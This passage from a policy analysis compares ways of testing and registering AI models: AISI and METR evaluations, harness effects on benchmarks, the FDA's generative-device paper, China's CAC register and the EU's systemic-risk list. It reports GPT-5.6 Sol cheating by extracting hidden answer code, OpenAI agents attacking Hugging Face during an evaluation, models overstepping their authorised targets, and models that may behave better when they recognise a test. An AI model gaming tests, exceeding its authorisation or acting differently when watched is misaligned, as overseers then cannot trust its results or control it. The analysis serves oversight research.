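The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent, which doesn't prove that the rates are equal. A direct comparison using Fisher's exact test is also inconclusive, because chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time if the two checkpoints were equally capable. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the true rates were 30 and 60 percent.

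The later checkpoint is probably better, because it also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier one had never done. But the ten attempts on The Last Ones don't show how much better it is. An authority that admitted only models with a success rate below 50 percent could easily have let the earlier checkpoint through by luck.

One success is enough to show that a model can do something. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because they may reflect the limits of the test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. For its shorter hacking exercises, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this cap and its simple software understate what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed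 so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle.

Other features of the test may make the model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. These features made the test too easy, but it was also too restrictive in another respect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

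The choice of comparator also affects what an official would conclude. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar benchmark scores when accusing Anthropic of exaggeration. If people can already buy one model, admitting an equally capable one adds little risk. But an authority that always compares applicants with the last model admitted also needs a fixed limit, because it could otherwise approve a long series of small increases that it would have refused as a single step.

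### How scoring and software change the result

METR, a research non-profit, had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the estimate draws on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

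GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
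| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper bound of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

The best rule depends on the claim. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. An official concerned about dangerous abilities might not, because finding a way into hidden files takes skill that the 11.3-hour figure doesn't reflect. Counting the attempts as full successes would overstate the model's ability, since it didn't do the task. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem when patients stop taking their tablets, and researchers handle it by writing down the rule before they see the data.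 An authority could require developers to do the same and to report the result under each reasonable rule.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was to check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

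Results can also change with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for OpenAI's flagship model, both published on its launch day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness.

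With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The Provider Adapter produced the better score and cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score.

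A similar change had already helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is still very large.

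ARC Prize now reports scores from both a common harness and the provider's own, because the first is fairer for comparing models and the second gives a better idea of what a model can do. An authority would need both for similar reasons. It should test a product with the harness that customers will use. For dangerous abilities, it should use the best harness that a capable outsider could plausibly build, since someone may build it after the model is listed. A register entry that leaves out the harness could describe a much weaker product than the one people use.

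### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Patients in a drug trial know they are in a trial, and blinding only has to hide which treatment they receive, whereas testers of a model may have to hide the test itself. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol but did not publish how often this occurred.

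After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. These results can't show whether Astra respects limits much better than its predecessor or is better at recognising this kind of test.

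Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers would see it overstep in about 1 percent of cases, a tenth of the real rate. Running 100,000 more tests would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10 percent.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This makes a clean result hard to interpret, which could seem unfair to a developer that has solved the problem. METR's answer is to examine the model's written reasoning and incidents from the company's internal use, as well as test scores. That requires much deeper access than outside testers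 usually get before a release.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

Even a model that never recognises a test can fail too rarely for testers to notice. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests with no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

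A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. This is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. To lower that limit to 30 failures, a developer would need to run a million tests without a single failure. The same arithmetic applies to a result like OpenAI's 0 percent. If there were no failures in 20 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

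The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often doubtful for a general-purpose model. It also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand different questions.

A model's failure rate in tests does not predict how often it will fail under deliberate misuse. If one prompt in a million gets past a filter, testers will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

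Medicine has the same difficulty with rare side effects, which is one reason companies have to keep reporting harm after approval. A popular AI service differs in how many times it is used. Its copies are also more alike than doctors are, so all of them can make the same mistake on the same day.

### Where AI tests are better

The greatest advantage of AI testing is that testers can copy a model exactly. A drug trial needs random assignment because no two patients are alike. An AI tester can give the same task to two copies of a model, one with a safety filter and one without, and repeat it until chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The tester can also let the model attempt something dangerous in an isolated simulation, where nobody gets hurt if the isolation holds.

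Repeating an AI test is cheap compared with repeating a clinical trial. Astra's Standard score cost $26,000, so a hundred runs at that price would cost $2.6 million, less than a tenth of Prasad and Makary's lowest figure for a pivotal drug trial. The score comes from a puzzle benchmark, which is no substitute for a safety test, so the comparison gives only an idea of scale. Drug regulators do not normally repeat a company's pivotal trial to check it, but an AI authority with access to the model could repeat the applicant's main tests and add secret ones that the developer could not have trained the model to pass.

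Developers can also rerun the same tests after every change to the product. This partly makes up for how quickly each result goes out of date, as long as the authority knows about the changes. Uplift trials have few of these advantages because they still need people and weeks of work.

### The FDA looks to medical training

The FDA, which also regulates medical devices, is already considering what evidence to ask for when a product's possible answers are too varied to test. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices that use AI to generate text or other content. The paper is not guidance, does not change policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

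The FDA's usual method is to test software on a representative sample of cases. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's concern that this may not be feasible for generative devices, because people can ask them so many things and they can answer in so many ways. Medical schools have a similar problem, since no examiner can test a student on every patient they might meet. Doctors therefore take examinations, practise under supervision and go through later checks. The FDA suggests assessing AI devices in a broadly similar way.

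How much evidence the FDA wanted would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, gives examples from the FDA's paper. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient how to adjust their insulin is high risk, even though the device only provides information in both cases.

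The FDA would want benchmark results for the finished product, not just the underlying model, before sale. The ten proposed benchmark areas include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, resisting manipulation and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. A device could fail by refusing too often, and sending every patient to an emergency department would also count as harm.

The company would then have to confirm that the device works in clinical conditions. It could use past patient data, or a "shadow deployment" in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Other options are consultations with trained actors, expert review of real cases and a prospective study, which follows new patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA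 may not always require a prospective study. When there is no single correct answer, the device could be compared with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a "median clinician in practice".

Once the product is on sale, the company might have to rerun the benchmarks regularly, ask clinicians to review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. It could make some changes to the product with only an internal record, but would need the FDA's permission first for others. The company and the FDA could also agree in advance on a plan that allows certain changes without a new application.

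An update by the maker of the underlying model is harder to control, because it can change the device without any action by the device company. The FDA asks how device companies should detect such updates. It also suggests a voluntary "master file", in which a model's maker would give the agency confidential information that device companies could cite as evidence in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file would not authorise the model for any use. It would therefore not serve as a positive list.

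The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Covington, another law firm, does not expect a separate standard of evidence for generative AI, but sees the FDA as willing to move some checks to after the sale (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Innolitics strongly supports this trade-off, arguing that a study before launch covers just one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this change and has lobbied for it since 2024, but its point about versions is sound.

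The main objection to relying on monitoring after release is that it detects harm only after the harm has begun. A second is the AI Now Institute's finding that the FDA's power drops once a product is on the market. Relying on monitoring seems reasonable when early mistakes are minor and the company can quickly withdraw the device. It is poorly suited to a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, or to weights that anyone can download.

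Medical training is an imperfect guide to AI. People who can pass medical examinations usually share many basic abilities that the examinations don't test. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard, so a good examination result is weaker evidence of a model's untested abilities than of a person's. The FDA's approach also depends on a stated medical use, so a frontier model sold for general purposes would need either many such assessments or a narrower listing.

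There is little practical experience to settle these arguments. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to a narrow, clinician-supervised product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the discussion paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis.

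### What tests can support in a dossier

A dossier is the evidence an applicant submits for listing, and each claim in it needs a suitable kind of evidence. Tests are best at showing that a model can do something, since one genuine success proves it. They are also good at showing that a new version performs no worse than the old one on the same tasks with the same harness, or that a filter blocks most attacks of a known type. Tests can show that a narrow product matches a human comparator on a fair sample of real cases. Each of these claims is about a particular version and setup, so the dossier should describe both.

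A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous needs an argument as well as test results. The developer should explain how hard the testers tried, whether scores were still rising when they stopped, and how much more an attacker with more money or better software could get from the model. A claim that a model gives beginners little help needs an uplift trial that states an upper limit on that help. If the trial used an earlier model, the developer would also have to explain why the result still applies.

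Behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model will behave equally well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. To show that, a developer also needs evidence from the model's internals or its everyday use. Alternatively, the developer can argue that its controls would contain the damage even if the model misbehaved. That argument belongs in a safety case, where officials can challenge each step.

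A claim that failures will stay rare over millions of uses depends on monitoring and on the developer's ability to correct or withdraw the product. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on withdrawal, so it would have to argue that the release is acceptable with no safeguards.

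## China's register of generative AI services

China requires a dossier from companies that want to offer a generative AI service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, reviews the documents, has the service tested and publishes a list of the services it accepts. This list is the closest thing to a positive list for AI now in operation, although the law describes the process only as a filing. The tests mainly check for illegal and politically unacceptable content.

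### Which services must file

The register's legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers and finds that the phrase generally covers every public-facing product, including ordinary chatbots and image generators.

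Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The government made this explicit after public comments on its draft. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) explain in *平衡与发展* that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies during research and reassured those that wanted AI tools for their own staff.

The Interim Measures refer back to 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed. Those rules gave a company ten working days after launch to file, and generative AI seemed to face the same light requirement. Regulators then added a second, stricter filing and began testing models before release.

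Scholars disagreed about whether the register amounted to licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators ran something closer to a licensing regime because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view, because officials get access to a product before launch and can keep it offline, which a pure notification register would not allow.

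### From application to listing

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that southern city, sets out the procedure. A company there that has built its own chatbot would go through these steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial office of the CAC and gets the filing form.
2. It assesses the model, writes a security assessment report and sets up test accounts.
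3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is dissatisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
4. The national office repeats the document review and makes its own technical assessment. If the model passes, the company receives a filing number. If not, it has to start the filing again.
5. The CAC adds the service to the list on its website, and the company displays its number to users.

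The dossier also describes the algorithm, training data and content moderation, and includes the user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials receive some test accounts with the company's extra content filters and some without, so they can examine both the product and the underlying model, a distinction that matters for a pair like Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

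A company can do the security assessment itself or hire an outside assessor, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The report may conclude that the service only partly meets the requirements, as long as the company explains why. Officials therefore use judgement as well as test scores to make the final decision.

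ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the process typically takes two to five months but varies a good deal. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the official testing to other agencies, though Bit Wise could not establish which ones. The CAC has not published its tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the main concern. Testing can take several rounds, with the company adjusting its model after each one.

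One lawyer remarked that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, but the CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the Chinese system can count the services that officials turned away or judge whether those decisions were right. Australia's PBAC, by contrast, publishes its reasons for refusing a medicine, so outsiders can debate decisions such as its refusal of donanemab.

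A product that directly calls a model already on the list needs only a lighter registration, which local offices handle. The company submits much of the same material but no security assessment report, and receives its own number. This saves work because one assessment can support many products, but it assumes the assessment still holds after another company adds instructions to the model. The case of the companion app AlienChat shows how that assumption can fail. A company that changes the model's weights has to make a full filing, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, which sells help with filing.

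### The tests in numbers

The current test standard is GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the main thresholds of the 2024 document.

| What the company checks | Minimum pool | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
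| Questions the model must refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | All data of each type | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

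The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, and the company should update it every month.

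The questions a model must not refuse cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A company therefore can't pass by making its model decline everything political.

For training data, the company must also sample each source before and after collection, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". That limit and the 90 percent pass mark are in the main text of the standard, while the other figures in the table come from an appendix of reference methods. The editors of the English translation question how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models there.

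China's censorship regime is stricter than the 90 percent pass mark makes it seem. The mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to the model's raw output, before any filters. The company must also screen what users type and suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

Luck matters less with 1,000 questions than with AISI's ten attempts, but a model that gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time would still pass about one time in six. If its developer could draw five fresh samples and submit the best, the model would have about a 60 percent chance of passing.

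A more serious weakness is that the company writes its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, without requiring the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment. A high score might only mean that the model has learned the test questions. The officials' own tests are presumably harder to prepare for, but outsiders can't tell because neither the questions nor the pass marks are published.

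### After an update or a breach

A company has to reassess its service in-house after an important update. The Interim Measures also require it to amend its filing when necessary, but ChinaTalk found that only a few developers refiled updates in 2022 and 2023. ChinaTalk also found that the records track families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published in November, records only one amended entry for September and October, although more than 1,100 services were already on the list. Developers almost certainly updated far more than one of those services in that time. So while an entry is good evidence of who is responsible for a service, it does little to show that anyone outside the company has tested the current version.

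A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, they can have it blocked.

The CAC may also conduct sweeps and take down unfiled services, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. App stores have enforced licensing rules too. A leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). The store told developers that they lacked the licences required under earlier rules on synthetic content.

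Apps already on the market must now show which listed model they use and its filing or registration number. This lets customers and app stores check a product without seeing its confidential dossier. Hadfield and colleagues hoped business customers would make similar checks under their registry.

### Dangerous capabilities and unlisted models

None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into a network, help a beginner make a pathogen or escape human control. A recipe for a weapon might count as prohibited content, but a model that refused to provide it would pass. The assessment doesn't test how much the model knows or what a determined user could get out of it. The standard also requires companies to guard against attacks on the model and check it for hidden backdoors, but these measures don't test whether the model could help hackers.

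The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction. Some Chinese companies may run such tests anyway, and officials may ask about them privately, but being on the register is not evidence of either.

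The exemption for non-public use creates another gap. According to ChinaTalk, the register excludes companies' internal systems, non-public research (including military research) and overseas operations. Officials may interpret "public-facing" broadly enough to include some products sold only to businesses, according to Bit Wise, but a laboratory could still run its most capable model internally without registering it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so a register limited to public services would not have covered them.

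China's register can control who offers an open-weight model to the public in China, but not who possesses it. AppInChina advises that a company running an open-source model itself to serve the Chinese public needs a full filing, even if it hasn't changed the weights. A developer that only posts a model for download probably doesn't have to file, because the Interim Measures apply to content services for the mainland public and don't mention publishing weights. The system also doesn't cover foreign users of the weights.

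### Growth of the list and cost to companies

The register is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the totals for August 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China gives the totals for October. The figures below for 2024 and June 2026 are later totals minus the additions made in between.

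| End of | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These totals count services of every size, from leading chatbots to narrow business tools, so they are a poor measure of how many frontier models China has. Larger figures usually refer to the older algorithm registry. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, for example, counts 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies by April 2025.

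In September and October 2026, new registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133, so most new entries now go through registration, the lighter process. The CAC has also begun to identify some new kinds of service. In July and August it reported seven filings for AI that runs on phones, and in September and October it reported three more, along with one for a service that imitates human interaction. Under rules added in the 2025 standard, AI that runs on a device must screen its output locally and download new keyword lists when the device is online.

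Critics of the process can point to months of waiting and repeated adjustments. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might concentrate on business customers or launch abroad first. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed filing, but this is weak evidence of obstruction because academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have wanted to release them. Better evidence is that the regulator's head promised in August 2024 to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with applications and was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models.

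The requirement did not prevent a large market from developing. The news report *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026) cites official figures showing that the number of users rose by 141.7 percent in a year, to 42.8 percent of the population, and that China had more than 6,000 AI companies. Nobody knows how much faster the market might have grown without the register. The rules also keep out foreign services that don't comply, which probably helped Chinese companies offset some of the cost of complying.

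China's experience is a weaker guide to the burden a stricter register would impose, because a company can put a few thousand questions to a model in days, whereas an uplift trial takes weeks.

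## The European Union's list of models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act gives extra duties to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to publish a list of those models. Unlike China, the EU does not have officials test public AI services before launch, so listing does not mean that a model has passed an official test. A model may also be legal to sell without being listed.

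### How a model gets onto the list

In the Act, "systemic risk" roughly means large-scale harm that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main examples: incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to people's basic rights. China's test standard has no test for several of these risks.

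A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model above its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training. A common rule of thumb estimates the number from a model's size and training data:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. McKernon and colleagues set their main threshold for a registry ten times higher. The EU's threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

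The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the criterion or when the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, but Article 52 doesn't require test results or a launch date.

The developer can argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

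The Commission can also add a model itself if the developer failed to report it or if the model meets other criteria in an annex to the Act, such as benchmark results or number of users. A small model with unusual abilities could therefore join the list. Its developer may ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission has to make the case for including a model below the threshold, whereas the developer has to show that a model above it is safe enough to leave out.

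### The missing list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, sixteen months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. Outsiders therefore can't check which models the list covers or whether any developer has persuaded the Commission to remove a model from it.

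Article 52 gives no date for the first edition of the list. The exception for trade secrets might justify leaving out a model still in training, because an entry would reveal an unreleased product. It is a much weaker reason for leaving out models that companies already advertise. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission declined in September to say which versions of certain models were available in the EU. Business customers could use even a bare list of names to see which suppliers have the extra duties.

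The Act also provides for a separate database of high-risk AI systems. It covers products with sensitive uses, and their suppliers make the entries. The list covers underlying models, whatever people use them for. For example, software that ranks job applicants would belong in the database, while the frontier model it was built on would belong on the list. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

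### What the developer owes

The duties come from the classification and not from publication, so developers already have them. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the relevant provision, adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
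- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. As the Arabic-language news site Arab48 explains, the Act exempts some open-source models from part of the documentation requirements, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

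The law leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can comply in other ways. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model in the class. The report has to cover:

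- the model's design, capabilities and expected uses;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, with what margin of safety, and what could overturn that conclusion;
- how it identified, tested and reduced each risk;
- any reports by outside evaluators;
- how the model changes the overall level of risk.

The second item makes the report something like a safety case, but the developer doesn't need its argument accepted before launch by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for launching.

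The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires a developer to assign four roles within the company (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance) and give the people in them enough money, staff, information and computing power. This gives officials someone to question when a report turns out to be wrong.

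### The AI Office and its experts

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities supervise many of the products built on them. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and first met shortly before enforcement began. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

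The panel's main formal power is to send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but isn't in it. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission can then classify the model or investigate it, but doesn't have to do either. Unlike an FDA advisory committee, which may vote on a drug before launch, the panel doesn't vote on models before launch.

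The European Commission may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to check whether the developer has complied when its documents don't settle the question. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure, and took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Officials can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. They can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the rules don't limit them to that. They can also inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs.

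That is much more access than outside testers usually get. It would allow officials to test a model without its filters and look for signs that it recognises a test. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging of their work where necessary, which helps keep test questions secret.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. A strict reading of the contracts rule could exclude many of the best-qualified testers, because the few organisations with experience of frontier models often gained it by working with the developers.

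These powers are a large change from early 2026. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, although the UK's AISI had already tested the model. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

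### Taking a model off the market

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal normally means ending further supply, and recall means getting back what customers already have.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Article 93 sets no such condition for requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even though these measures are harsher. Before a request is made, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

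The Commission could therefore legally request a model's withdrawal without testing it first. In practice it would want strong evidence, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and the developer could challenge them in court. The option to act before testing is still useful, because a full evaluation could take too long in an emergency.

Under the procedural rules, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring approval for a model, but the Commission has to justify blocking it.

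A developer that has fulfilled all its duties could argue that the second condition is not met, even if its model turns out to be dangerous. The Commission might answer that the danger shows the developer has not reduced the model's systemic risks and is therefore in breach. A developer might also question whether procedural rules can create such a power when Article 93 provides only for requests.

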